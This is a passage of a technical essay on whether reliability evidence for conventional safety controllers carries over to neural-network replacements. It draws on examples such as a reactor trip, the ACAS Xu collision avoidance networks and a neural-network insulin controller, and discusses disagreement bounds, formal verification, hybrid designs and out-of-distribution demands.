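The company might be able to justify the stronger claim here. Salako and colleagues describe a similar case, in which engineers test a system in a deliberately stressful environment. Suppose demands of type *i* cause a failure with probability *q*ᵢ in both environments, and the types with a high *q*ᵢ are rarer in real use than in the tests. The pfd is then lower in real use than in the tests, whatever the exact values of *q*ᵢ. The same reasoning applies to summer if adverse scenarios are harder for the car and each type of scenario is equally dangerous in both seasons.

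With φ = 0.9 and 200 clean summer scenarios, unconditional improvement would allow up to 91.5% confidence, and an unlimited winter record would replace about 900 summer scenarios. The company would still have to argue that its 90% confidence holds for a nearly perfect car as well as a mediocre one. That isn't obvious, because a car that handles rain and darkness well may have most of its remaining failures in ordinary conditions.

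### Which claim a learned replacement can support

Salako and colleagues give six examples of reasons to believe that B is no worse than A, and the reasons lead to different claims:

| Reason | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Engineers built B to A's specification with better methods | Plain claim |
| B is A with known defects removed | Unconditional improvement |
| B is A with an independent safety monitor added | Unconditional improvement |
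| Demands known to be harder for the system are rarer in B's environment | Unconditional improvement |
| Demands that design faults usually affect are rarer in B's environment | A lower expected pfd for B |
| A commercial component moves to an environment that is less stressful for products of its kind | Plain claim |

Replacing a reactor trip with a neural network belongs in the first row, if anywhere. Even there, the operator would need statistics showing that networks trained this way are usually at least as reliable as conventional trips.

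Such statistics would describe two populations of systems. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues imagine an assessor who picks one system of each type at random and finds that the newer type, B, is no less safe than the older type, A, in a fraction φ of the pairs. Suppose every B-type system has a pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁴, while 95% of A-type systems have 10⁻³ and the other 5% have 10⁻⁵, so that B is no worse in 95% of random pairs. If a long record then shows that this particular A is one of the 5%, B is certainly worse. B's pfd hasn't changed, but A's record no longer supports it. The claim that systems built this way are usually better is therefore only a plain claim.

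An argument for unconditional improvement has to concern these two particular designs. One way to make it is to show that B's failures are a *subset* of A's. Let *U*_A be the set of demands on which A fails and *U*_B the set on which B fails. If every demand in *U*_B is also in *U*_A, then

pfd_B = Σ P(*D*) over *U*_B ≤ Σ P(*D*) over *U*_A = pfd_A.

The inequality holds even if nobody knows which demands are in either set or how likely they are. It holds whether A is poor or nearly perfect, and under any operational profile, as long as both systems face the same one. Some doubt remains, because an addition meant to improve safety occasionally does harm. The size of that doubt, 1 − φ, is based on the history of such cases.

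Adding B to A can produce this relationship, but replacing A with B doesn't guarantee it. When the valve is half closed, A trips but B may not. If B misses even one demand that A handles, B's failures are no longer a subset of A's, even if B handles a hundred others that A would miss. B may still have the lower pfd, but that now depends on how often each kind of demand occurs. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) raises the related problem that self-driving cars may reduce risk overall while transferring some of it to other people.

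A simulation shows that a learned controller can improve on average and still fail in new ways. For *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved it at five stages of training. They ran each version through the same 2,400 scenarios, then replayed the drives with a separate safety monitor that braked for obstacles it detected by laser.

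In traffic with twice the normal number of vehicles, the fifth version by itself crashed 0.51 times per kilometre, 26% less often than the second version, which crashed 0.69 times. With the monitor active, the fifth version crashed 0.204 times per kilometre, 18% more often than the second, which crashed 0.1725 times.

Crashes that the monitor failed to prevent were more frequent with the fifth version than with the second. If the fifth version had crashed only in situations where the second also crashed, these crashes should have become less frequent or stayed the same. The increase therefore suggests that further training introduced kinds of failure that the second version didn't have. This is strong evidence but not proof, because the two versions drive differently and never meet exactly the same situations. All five versions were also far less safe than any real product. Terrosi and colleagues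 present the result only as proof that such surprises can happen, and make no claim about how common they are.

An inspector can find out which claim the operator is making by asking whether the operator would still be 95% sure that the network was at least as good as the old trip if new evidence showed that the trip was almost perfect. An operator whose argument rests on better development methods would have to say no. Salako and colleagues call choosing the stronger form anyway, because it gives a better number, "an unethical and dangerous practice".

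The operator could say yes if it had a proof about the network itself. Suppose engineers proved that B outputs "trip" for every combination of inputs in which at least two temperatures exceed A's setpoint, whatever the pressure, flow and neutron flux. Then A's design would also miss any demand that B missed through a design fault. The proof wouldn't cover a broken processor, which needs its own failure data, and B would have to trip during the same harmless events as A. But the proof would cover the half-closed valve even if nobody had thought of that case.

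## Learned copies of an existing controller

Engineers can also train network B to produce the same output as A, rather than teaching it directly which events require a trip. B is then a learned copy of A, which is the most favourable case for reusing A's evidence. How much of that evidence applies to B depends on how often the two respond differently.

### The disagreement bound

Suppose B fails on some demand. Either A would have failed on it too, or A would have handled it, in which case the two systems respond differently. If *D* is the set of demands on which they differ, and *d* is the probability that a random demand belongs to it, then

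*U*_B ⊆ *U*_A ∪ *D*, so pfd_B ≤ pfd_A + *d*.

Swapping A and B gives pfd_A ≤ pfd_B + *d*. A close copy therefore cannot be much worse or much better than the original.

To estimate *d*, engineers present *n* representative demands to both systems and count the differences. If they find none, the formula for failure-free tests applies to differences instead of failures, and at 95% confidence

*d* ≤ ln 20/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

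Three thousand demands without a difference give *d* ≤ 10⁻³. A single difference among them would raise the bound to about 0.0016.

If A's pfd is at most 10⁻³, then B's is at most 2 × 10⁻³, which exceeds the operator's target. The operator needs either a better bound on A or many more comparisons. If A and B agree on all 300,000 demands, the bound on *d* falls to 10⁻⁵ and the bound on B's pfd falls to 1.01 × 10⁻³.

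The bound adds very little for the reactor trip, because 3,000 demands on which B trips would show directly that its pfd is at most 10⁻³. It is more useful where the right response is hard to specify, such as when a collision avoidance system has to choose between turning left and turning right, or an insulin controller has to choose a dose. A's output can then serve as the reference answer. Engineers can replay recorded inputs to B, or run B in *shadow mode*, where it receives live inputs but controls nothing.

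Recordings of A can be used to test B even when the controller acts many times during one demand and each action affects the inputs that follow. Until their outputs first differ, B would have produced the same events as A, so a recorded encounter with no differences is equivalent to one with B in control. After the first difference, the recording no longer shows what would have happened under B, so engineers should count the whole encounter as different. This makes *d* larger than the error rate per decision. If an encounter has 40 decisions and B matches A on 99.9% of them, the two could differ in up to 4% of encounters.

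When a controller's output is a continuous quantity, such as a dose, a learned copy is unlikely to match it exactly. Engineers then have to choose a tolerance and show that differences within it are harmless, which is difficult if small errors build up over time.

The demands must still be representative. If B shadows the reactor trip and engineers compare the outputs once a second, they get about 31 million comparisons a year but only about one demand. In the rest, neither A nor B trips, which provides almost no evidence about *d*. If the engineers compare B with a simulation of A's logic, they also have to add the chance that B's processor breaks down.

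B also inherits A's faults. If A's setpoint is too high for some fast event, a perfect copy will trip too late as well. It will also trip in the same harmless events as A. A faithful copy makes sense only when A's behaviour is satisfactory and A needs replacing for some other reason.

### ACAS Xu: a table too large for the aircraft

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which is meant to replace the collision avoidance system in today's airliners. About once a second, it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right.

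Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as a *Markov decision process*, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. They used the model to calculate a score for every advisory in every state, and stored the scores in a table. Each state consists of the previous advisory and six measurements, including the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and the speeds of both aircraft. In flight, the system looks up the current state and selects the advisory with the best score.

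The problem with the table is its size. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw results of such models take up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, but it still exceeded 2 GB. The latest versions of one current flight management computer have 512 MB of memory.

Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine intervals of time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together the networks occupy about 3 MB (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*), nearly 700 times less than the table.

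*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) notes that the networks can sometimes outperform the table because their output varies smoothly between the table's entries. The disagreement bound doesn't reflect this improvement because it counts every difference between the network and the table as a possible failure.

Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If the network and the table agreed in all of that many representative encounters, *d* would be at most 2 × 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient because it cannot prove that the networks never behave faultily. A bound of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter would be ample for many safety functions, but unlike a proof that covers every input, it relies entirely on the simulated encounters resembling real ones.

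### What formal verification has proved

Katz and colleagues built a solver, Reluplex, to produce such proofs. Each unit in these networks calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs either that sum or zero, whichever is larger. Once we specify which units output zero, the network reduces to a linear function, and a question about it becomes a set of linear inequalities. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of zero and nonzero outputs, which is too many to check one by one. Reluplex is designed to split as few units as possible into cases.

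The user specifies a region of inputs and a property that the output should have there. For example, the property might be that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. The solver either proves the property or finds an input that violates it. Katz and colleagues checked early ACAS Xu networks against ten properties, and not every network satisfied all the properties that applied to it. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) proposed adding a layer that corrects any output that would break a constraint. With this layer, all 45 networks satisfied all their constraints.

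Ten properties still specify far less than a table with millions of entries. A network can satisfy all ten and turn left where the table would turn right, so these proofs put no limit on *d*.

Clavière and colleagues investigated whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice can collide with another. They modelled two aircraft at the same altitude, flying at fixed speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second. The second aircraft flies straight and does not try to avoid the first. An encounter begins when they are 8,000 feet apart, and a separation of less than 500 feet counts as a collision.

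The researchers divided the continuous range of possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 small boxes. For each box, they calculated a region containing every state the aircraft could reach in the next second, and identified every advisory the networks could give. They repeated this for each of those advisories, covering up to 20 seconds of the encounter. If none of the regions touched the collision circle and the other aircraft had left sensor range by the end, every encounter starting in that box was safe. Otherwise they split the box into eight smaller ones and tried again, at most twice.

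After about 12 days of computing, 90.3% of the starting states had been proved safe. The share was only around 75% for aircraft approaching from the left or right.

The other 9.7% of states may still be safe. The calculated regions include states that no real flight would reach, so a region may touch the collision circle even though no aircraft would. The 90.3% is a share of starting states, not a probability, and if most real encounters begin with an aircraft approaching from the side, the proof covers a smaller share of them. Clavière and colleagues suggest switching to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in an unproved state.

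Their proof makes no use of the table. It would hold even if the networks and the table disagreed everywhere, so it replaces old evidence instead of transferring it. The same is true of *barrier certificates*, which Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, used for a network that had learned to steer a simulated car by trial and error. They looked for a function β of the car's state with three properties:

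- β ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- β > 0 in every unsafe state.
- β is decreasing wherever β = 0.

To become unsafe, the car would have to pass through β = 0 while β was increasing, which the last property rules out. The guarantee has no time limit, whereas the collision study covered 20 seconds. The proof covers networks with up to a thousand units, but only for a car following a straight path at constant speed. It also assumes that the controller in the vehicle uses exactly the weights and functions that the solver analysed.

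Verification tools have improved since then but remain limited. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of methods for aircraft collision avoidance, which found that no existing tool was both complete (able to find a proof whenever the property is true) and able to handle large problems. They also report that researchers had used formal verification to prove selected properties of these systems, but not to prove agreement with every entry in the table.

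### Keeping the table where the network differs

A hybrid design can remove the remaining differences without a perfect network. Damour and colleagues proposed one for ACAS Xu in 2021, and Christensen and colleagues describe it in detail. The engineers divide the input space into boxes whose edges are the table's grid values. For each box, a verification tool checks whether every advisory the network could give is consistent with the table. If the tool cannot confirm this, the engineers keep the table's entries for that box. In flight, a small program uses the table's entry if the current state falls in one of the stored boxes, and otherwise uses the network.

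Damour and colleagues tried this on a reduced problem of 304,000 boxes, with fixed speeds and no time left before loss of vertical separation. Their two best networks agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. The stored parts of the table took up only 162 kB and 39 kB.

A network that agreed with the table in 95% of boxes would be a poor replacement by itself. Its *d* could be much more than 5%, because disagreements tend to occur at the boundaries where one advisory changes to another, and a real encounter may cross several of them. The hybrid reduces *d* to zero for the problem it covers, so its design fails only where the table would also fail. This supports a claim of unconditional improvement. The remaining doubt concerns the verification tool, the small checking program and the processor, which engineers can all examine by conventional methods.

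Christensen and colleagues built hybrids for two simplified, open-source systems, HCAS for horizontal manoeuvres and VCAS for vertical ones. They trained the networks on every grid point in the tables, tested them on the same points, and stored a correction for each point that a network got wrong, so a less accurate network only needs more corrections. Testing on the training data is legitimate here because the tables are finite and there are no other grid points to test. It is normally a serious mistake because it hides failures on new inputs.

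| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in all | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and corrections | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Size of a plain list of advisories, one byte per point | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The last row is calculated from the number of grid points. The hybrid rounds each state to the nearest grid point before responding, so a plain list of the right advisory at each point would give identical advice, in less memory and with no network to certify. This undermines the case for a network in these two examples. Christensen and colleagues compare their sizes with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X would need, but that system covers far more states than HCAS or VCAS. They estimate that more compact storage would reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB, while packing two advisories into each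 byte would reduce the plain list to about 17 MiB.

A network might still save memory at full scale, which they estimate at about 1.2 billion states for each part of ACAS Xu. They have not built a hybrid of that size and warn that it would be considerably larger than their examples.

Rounding also affects the guarantee. The original table-based systems interpolate instead of rounding, estimating each score from those at the surrounding grid points. Suppose "left" scores 10 and "right" scores 8 at one grid point, while at the next "left" scores 4 and "right" scores 12. The interpolated scores are equal a fifth of the way across, so the original switches from left to right there. The hybrid, which rounds, switches halfway across, so between those two places it turns left where the original turns right.

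The 100% agreement therefore applies only at the grid points. In flight, nearly every state lies between them, and *d* is unknown until someone measures it on real or simulated encounters. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this difference and leave a guarantee between grid points to future work. The box method of Damour and colleagues does cover continuous regions.

### Where certification stands

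One of the main problems in certifying a neural network is the lack of a complete specification, which a table provides. Damour's hybrid has the table as its specification, so exact agreement with the table shows that the hybrid meets its requirements. The table could still be wrong. If the model of aircraft motion left out some manoeuvre, both the table and its copy would give bad advice when a pilot made it.

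The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants applicants to quantify how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. EASA concedes in its guidance that the usual statistical bounds are too loose for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that an exhaustive comparison reduces the gap to zero at the grid points and also meets several of EASA's other objectives. This is their reading of the guidance, not an EASA decision. They used the 2024 edition, and a proposed new edition was open for consultation when they wrote. They describe AS6983, an industry standard for machine learning in aviation, as forthcoming.

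In aviation, software is graded by how serious its failure would be, from level A for catastrophic failures down to level E. According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have shown that machine learning can fit the conventional process up to level C for a few applications, such as recognising runway signs. More critical functions need new methods of assurance.

### An insulin controller copied into a network

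An artificial pancreas measures the glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes, calculates an insulin dose and delivers it through a pump. The University of Virginia had developed an algorithm that calculates the dose by *model predictive control*, which predicts how glucose will respond to different doses and chooses the best one. Those predictions take a lot of computing for a device worn on the body. The researchers therefore made a neural network version of the algorithm and tested it against the original.

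The trial protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), notes that the original algorithm was already approved for use in research and had been tested in three randomised trials. That record helped to justify testing the network in patients, but the researchers did not treat it as a substitute for a trial. Both versions counted as investigational devices.

According to the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024), fifteen adults stayed at a hotel and used the neural network and the original controller for 20 hours each. The order was random, and everyone knew which version was running, according to the trial's registry entry on Veeva, *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*. Glucose stayed in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. The network needed about a sixth of the computing.

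Each participant used both versions, so differences between people did not distort the comparison. One percentage point of a day is only about 14 minutes. The result is good evidence that the network controls glucose about as well as the original controller over an ordinary day.

A trial in which 15 people use the network for 20 hours each is very weak evidence about rare harm, because it covers only 300 hours. Even if nobody had a serious event, such as a severe low in blood glucose, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be 3/300, or one event every 100 hours. That is nearly 90 events a year for someone who wears the device all the time. To show that such events happen less than once in ten years of use, researchers would need about 30 patient-years without one, or about 13,000 sessions of 20 hours. Time in range doesn't provide the missing evidence, because it counts a minute slightly above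 the range the same as a minute of dangerously low glucose.

The trial also compared the two algorithms' results, not their doses, so it does not provide a value for *d*. A test of a later version of the network came closer to providing one. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, report that this version takes up 11 Kb, about 300 times less than its predecessor. On past data, 99% of its insulin commands were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's, and none deviated while glucose was below 70 mg/dL, the bottom of the target range.

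These figures are encouraging, but if the system issues a command every five minutes, about three of its 288 daily commands fall outside the tolerance, and how far outside matters a great deal. Deviations within the tolerance also matter if most are in the same direction. If all 288 were too high by the limit of 31.7 thousandths of a unit, the excess would be about nine units a day, a large amount for many patients. Agreement at low glucose is also less reassuring than it seems, because insulin works for hours and the dose that causes a dangerous low is given before glucose falls.

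In *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*, Pryor and colleagues (2025) tested this version on six adults for a week. Time in range was 66.4%, compared with 63.3% under the participants' usual care, and time below range was 1.6%, compared with 0.9%. There were no serious adverse events. The trial compared the network with commercial insulin systems, not with the algorithm it copies, so it adds no evidence that the network and the algorithm are equivalent. Pryor and colleagues call for larger trials. Rodrigues and colleagues found only seven randomised trials of any AI system for managing insulin, and concluded that small samples and short follow-up limit the evidence.

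The researchers could learn more about *d* by feeding the network the glucose readings recorded in the original algorithm's three earlier trials. They could then examine every dose that differed from the original algorithm's by more than a clinically justified tolerance. This would test the network on realistic inputs without putting another patient at risk.

Boris Kovatchev, who directs the university's diabetes technology centre, also wants the network to learn from the person wearing it. This might improve treatment, but any improvement would make the network differ from the original controller, so the researchers would have to repeat the comparison for each patient's version.

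## Demands outside the training distribution

A network can match the old controller on every demand in a comparison and still respond differently to one that nobody thought to include. An input is *out of distribution* when it is unlike those used to train or test the controller. Such inputs matter more for a safety function than for most uses of machine learning, because demands are rare. The reactor has had about thirty demands in thirty years, so nearly all of B's training and test events come from a simulator, which produces only the kinds of event that someone built into it.

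### What determines the response

If A's setpoint is 330 °C, the drawing shows that A will trip at 331 °C and also at 400 °C, even though the coolant in this plant has never been that hot. No drawing shows what B will do at 400 °C. Training adjusted B's weights to give the right output on cooler events, and B's output at 400 °C is a by-product of those weights.

A small example shows how badly this can go. Suppose that in every simulated event the coolant's temperature rise *t* and its loss of flow *f* go up together, and engineers scale both so that the reactor should trip when they exceed 1. Two networks trip when their score exceeds 1, and they calculate it differently:

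score₁ = *t*  and  score₂ = 0.2*t* + 0.8*f*.

Since *t* = *f* in every simulated event, the networks always make the same decision on these events, and testing on more events from that simulator cannot distinguish them. Deposits then build up in a heat exchanger and the coolant overheats at full flow, so *t* = 2 and *f* = 0. The network that uses only temperature scores 2 and trips, while the other scores 0.4 and does not.

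In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data (examples from the same source that were not used in training). They ran stress tests, which probe a particular behaviour with specially chosen inputs, on models that differed only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. In every application they examined, including medical imaging and predictions from health records, models with equal held-out scores got different results on the stress tests.

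None of those applications was a safety controller, and the models are now old. But the problem arises because the training data do not determine the weights, which is also true of B. If the operator retrains B with a new seed, they need to repeat the stress tests even if the test score is the same.

### A bound on the new failure probability

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines a network's failure probability as the total probability of all the inputs it gets wrong. If the weights are fixed, those inputs stay the same, so a new environment changes only their probabilities.

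This leads to a simple bound. Suppose no familiar demand becomes more than *w* times as frequent in the new environment. The familiar failures then contribute at most *w* times the old pfd. Nothing is known about demands outside the old range, so the network might fail on all of them:

pfd_new ≤ *w* × pfd_old + P(demand outside the old range).

With *w* = 3, an old pfd of 10⁻⁴ and 0.2% of demands outside the old range, the bound is

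3 × 10⁻⁴ + 2 × 10⁻³ = 2.3 × 10⁻³.

Only one demand in 500 is unfamiliar, but those demands account for 87% of the bound. More testing on familiar demands would therefore barely lower the bound. Even if the old pfd turned out to be ten times lower, the bound would fall only to 2.03 × 10⁻³.

Meeting the operator's target of 10⁻³ with the same *w* and old pfd requires an unfamiliar share of at most 7 × 10⁻⁴. Showing this with 99% confidence would take about 6,600 real demands, all of them familiar. Simulated demands cannot replace them, because the aim is to estimate how often real demands differ from anything the simulator produces. If all thirty recorded demands were of kinds that B had seen in training, the unfamiliar share could be as high as 14%.

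The bound is more useful when an environment changes in a known way. When the self-driving car studied by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues moves from winter to summer, only ordinary scenarios become more frequent, rising from 86% to 91% of the total, so *w* is 0.91/0.86, or about 1.06. If summer brings no new scenarios and the mix within each kind stays the same, the car's failure probability can rise by at most 6%. This limit doesn't depend on anyone's confidence that summer is safer. But if just 0.1% of summer scenarios were new, failures in those scenarios alone could reach the target of 10⁻³.

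### Conventional systems also meet surprises

The same bound applies to A, which nobody has tested in every possible accident either. Conventional systems do fail in conditions their designers never considered, as Ariane 5 did.

If a system fails on a share *r* of the unfamiliar demands, those demands contribute only *r* × P(outside) to its pfd. For A, the drawing and some physics support a small *r*, because A trips on hot coolant whatever heated it. With *r* = 0.01, the bound in the example falls from 2.3 × 10⁻³ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. For B, engineers have no reason to assume any *r* below 1 without further tests or a proof.

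A also encounters fewer unfamiliar demands, because it reads only temperature. If engineers divide each signal into ten ranges, A has ten possible inputs, while B's four signals (temperature, pressure, flow and neutron flux) can combine in 10,000 ways. Even 4,600 simulated demands, each ending in a different combination, would leave more than half of the combinations empty. Many combinations are physically impossible, but someone has to identify them.

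The Ariane engineers could have found their fault on paper by checking the unprotected variables on their list against the new trajectory. Engineers can't read such a list from a network's weights. A proof that B always trips when A does could take the place of that check, because it also covers inputs nobody has sampled.

Conventional designs lose this advantage as they become more complicated. In Ladkin's story, no drawing of the temperature sensor would have shown that a new chip could make it fail. The objection is therefore fair for a complicated conventional system but weak for a comparator with one setpoint.

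### Measuring how representative the tests are

Engineers can check whether their tests resemble real use before relying on the results. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, divide driving into 32 categories by weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed. If *s*ₖ is the share of tests in category *k* and *o*ₖ is its share of real driving, the *total variation distance* is

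*D* = ½ Σ |*s*ₖ − *o*ₖ|.

*D* is the largest difference between the two shares for any group of categories. Nobody knows the real shares exactly, so the method estimates them from a limited number of observations and a prior belief. It repeats the calculation with weaker and stronger priors and reports a range for *D*.

The paper's example uses 1,600 synthetic test scenarios, with difficult ones deliberately over-represented. Adverse weather, for instance, gets 1.4 times its normal weight. The reported *D* is only 0.0011 to 0.0045, which the paper interprets as highly representative but is surprisingly low for such a skewed test set. *D* also grows almost in proportion to the strength of the prior and would be zero without one. This would happen if the "observed" driving were the test scenarios themselves, and the paper describes no separate sample of real driving. Applying its sampling weights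 to its assumed driving frequencies gives a *D* of about 0.11. The example therefore illustrates the method but is not evidence that any real test set is representative.

Even 0.0045 would be a large distance for a safety system. All the failures could lie in categories that the tests underrepresent, so a system with a pfd of 10⁻³ in the tests could have a pfd as high as 5.5 × 10⁻³ in use. With a *D* of 0.11, the upper bound rises to 0.111, which is too high to be useful.

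The ratio *w* works much better here. The most underrepresented category is fast daytime driving on a clear highway in light traffic, which makes up about 13.3% of the assumed driving but only 8.9% of the tests. The pfd in use is therefore at most 1.5 times the pfd in the tests. For a system that rarely fails, engineers should use the largest ratio instead of the total distance. By that measure, testing difficult conditions more often weakens the evidence only slightly.

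Both measures can miss differences within a category. The category "adverse weather, urban, night" includes both drizzle and blizzards, so a test set whose only adverse weather is drizzle could still match the real share for that category. Finer categories reduce this problem but become too numerous to fill with test cases, since twenty variables with two values each produce about a million categories.

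### Twelve images of one sign

Pai's example is a system that warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft about no-entry signs. A network examines twelve camera images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The system is allowed to miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. If the network misses a sign in 10% of images, and the misses are independent, the chance of seven or more misses is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, well within the limit.

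Pai calculates that measuring the miss rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points takes 26,393 independent images from a representative distribution. But twelve images of the same sign are hardly independent. If one sign in a thousand is half covered in snow, and the network misses it in all twelve images, the system misses at least one sign in a thousand, which is five times the limit. Yet the average miss rate per image rises only from 10% to 10.09%, a change far too small to detect reliably with 26,393 images.

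Tests should therefore count signs as well as images. The conventional system being replaced might have no failure probability to compare against, because aviation guidelines deliberately avoid assigning failure probabilities to software and rely on a rigorous development process instead.

### When the controller causes the shift

Unlike a reactor trip, which acts once and ends the event, an insulin controller gives a dose every few minutes, and each dose affects later glucose readings. If a learned copy of the original algorithm gives a slightly wrong dose, the next reading may be one that the original would never have produced. The copy has no training data for that reading, so its next error may be larger. Its inputs can therefore drift away from the training data even though the patient hasn't changed.

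Ross and Bagnell derived a worst-case bound for this in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it. Suppose a copy makes a mistake with average probability ε per step in the states that the original visits. Over *T* steps, the chance that it ever departs from the original is at most *T*ε. Once it has departed, it might make a mistake at every remaining step, of which there are at most *T*. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

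*T* × *T*ε = *T*²ε.

For 40 decisions and an ε of 0.001, the bound is 1.6 mistakes, compared with 0.04 if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes. The disagreement bound for copies does not get worse, because one mismatch already counts against the whole encounter. The squared number of decisions in the first bound matters when harm accumulates over time, as it does with too much insulin.

The growth becomes linear if the original could recover from a mistake within a few steps and the training data include the states that the copy reaches. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger to collect such data. Engineers run the copy, record what the original would have done in each state the copy reached, add these answers to the training data and train again. Getting the answers is laborious when the original is a human driver but needs only computing time when it is a table or an algorithm,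 which is an advantage of replacing a conventional controller.

A controller that learns by trial and error also trains on states its own actions lead to, but usually in a simulator. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires the simulator to reproduce the real dynamics and cover the whole operating environment.

Growth with the square of the duration is not inevitable, even without DAgger. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that the growth can be linear for a deterministic original if the network can represent it exactly and training uses a suitable measure of error. If the total harm in one run has a fixed limit, the duration need not matter. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the copies worse relative to the original.

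That argument needs the copy to match the original exactly most of the time. This is realistic for a choice among five collision advisories, but not for a continuous quantity such as a dose. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, for continuous quantities, a smooth, deterministic copy can make errors that grow exponentially with duration. An error that grew by 10% per step would be about 14,000 times as large after a hundred steps. Exponential growth can occur even when the original controller is simple and the system settles by itself after a disturbance.

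They also simulated a system of this kind that they had designed to be hard to copy. Plain copying accumulated large errors. Copies that issued four or eight actions at a time did better, but applying no control eventually did better than every learned controller. A real plant may be much easier to copy, but low error on recorded data does not show this.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains when two remedies work. If the system settles by itself, the copy can issue several actions before it uses the next measurement. This prevents exponential growth in the copy's errors, but a safety controller that worked this way would respond late to a new hazard. If the system does not settle by itself, recordings of the original's normal behaviour may not be enough for any learning method.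 Engineers can then add random noise to the original's actions while recording, so that the data include its recoveries. On a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods such as DAgger.

Comparing the insulin network's doses with the original's on old recordings would be only a first step, because the glucose levels in those recordings followed the original's doses. Researchers would also have to run the network on simulated patients, where later glucose levels depend on its own doses.

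### What the records must contain

An operator can estimate *w* and the unfamiliar share only from records that describe the demands in enough detail. If A's log contains only temperatures, the operator cannot tell whether pressure, flow and neutron flux during past demands resembled those in B's training events.

The records must also show whether each decision was right, which is harder to determine when the decision changes what happens next. Salako and Muhammad discuss a safety monitor that either lets a self-driving car continue or intervenes. If the car continues, later measurements usually show whether that was safe. If the monitor brakes, analysts have to estimate what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on their model. An early trip by B raises the same problem, because once the rods have fallen, nobody can observe whether the temperature would have come down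 by itself.

After a failure, omitting the type of failure from the log can greatly reduce how much further evidence is required. In one example, an assessor has reached 95% confidence in a target after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, and then the monitor makes one mistake. If the log records whether the monitor missed a hazard or intervened unnecessarily, the worst-case calculation requires about 10¹³ further correct decisions to restore that confidence. If the log records only "failure", the calculation requires about a thousandth as many. If there have been no failures, the missing detail makes no difference.

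A good monitor might almost never make one of the two kinds of mistake, so seeing that kind even once is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. A log that doesn't record the type of each mistake hides this evidence. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor *never* makes one kind of mistake, no amount of later success restores confidence in the monitor after a mistake of that kind. When the log doesn't give the type, a cautious assessor can calculate the confidence for every possibility and use the lowest value.

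A long record without failures may also result from a long period of easy conditions, which is one way successes can cluster. An assessor can check for this only if someone recorded the conditions.

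## Self-diagnostics and safety monitors

Safety systems spend nearly all their time on standby, so a part can break without anyone noticing. Many systems therefore test themselves. They write a pattern into memory and read it back, or compare three sensors that should agree, and raise an alarm if something is wrong. The old system's safety case usually takes credit for these tests. The same credit is harder to justify for a learned controller, because most self-tests detect broken parts, and a network can give a wrong answer when no part is broken.

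### How self-tests enter the claim

When an electronic channel gets a full test every *T* hours, a fault that occurs between tests stays hidden until the next one. If dangerous faults occur at a constant rate λ, the probability that the channel has failed by time *t* after a test is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), or about λ*t*. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* describes the average probability of failure on demand (pfd) as the average of this probability over the test interval, which is about λ*T*/2. According to *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, the formula suits functions with at most one demand a year and at most two demands per full test. It also assumes that repairs are quick compared with the test interval.

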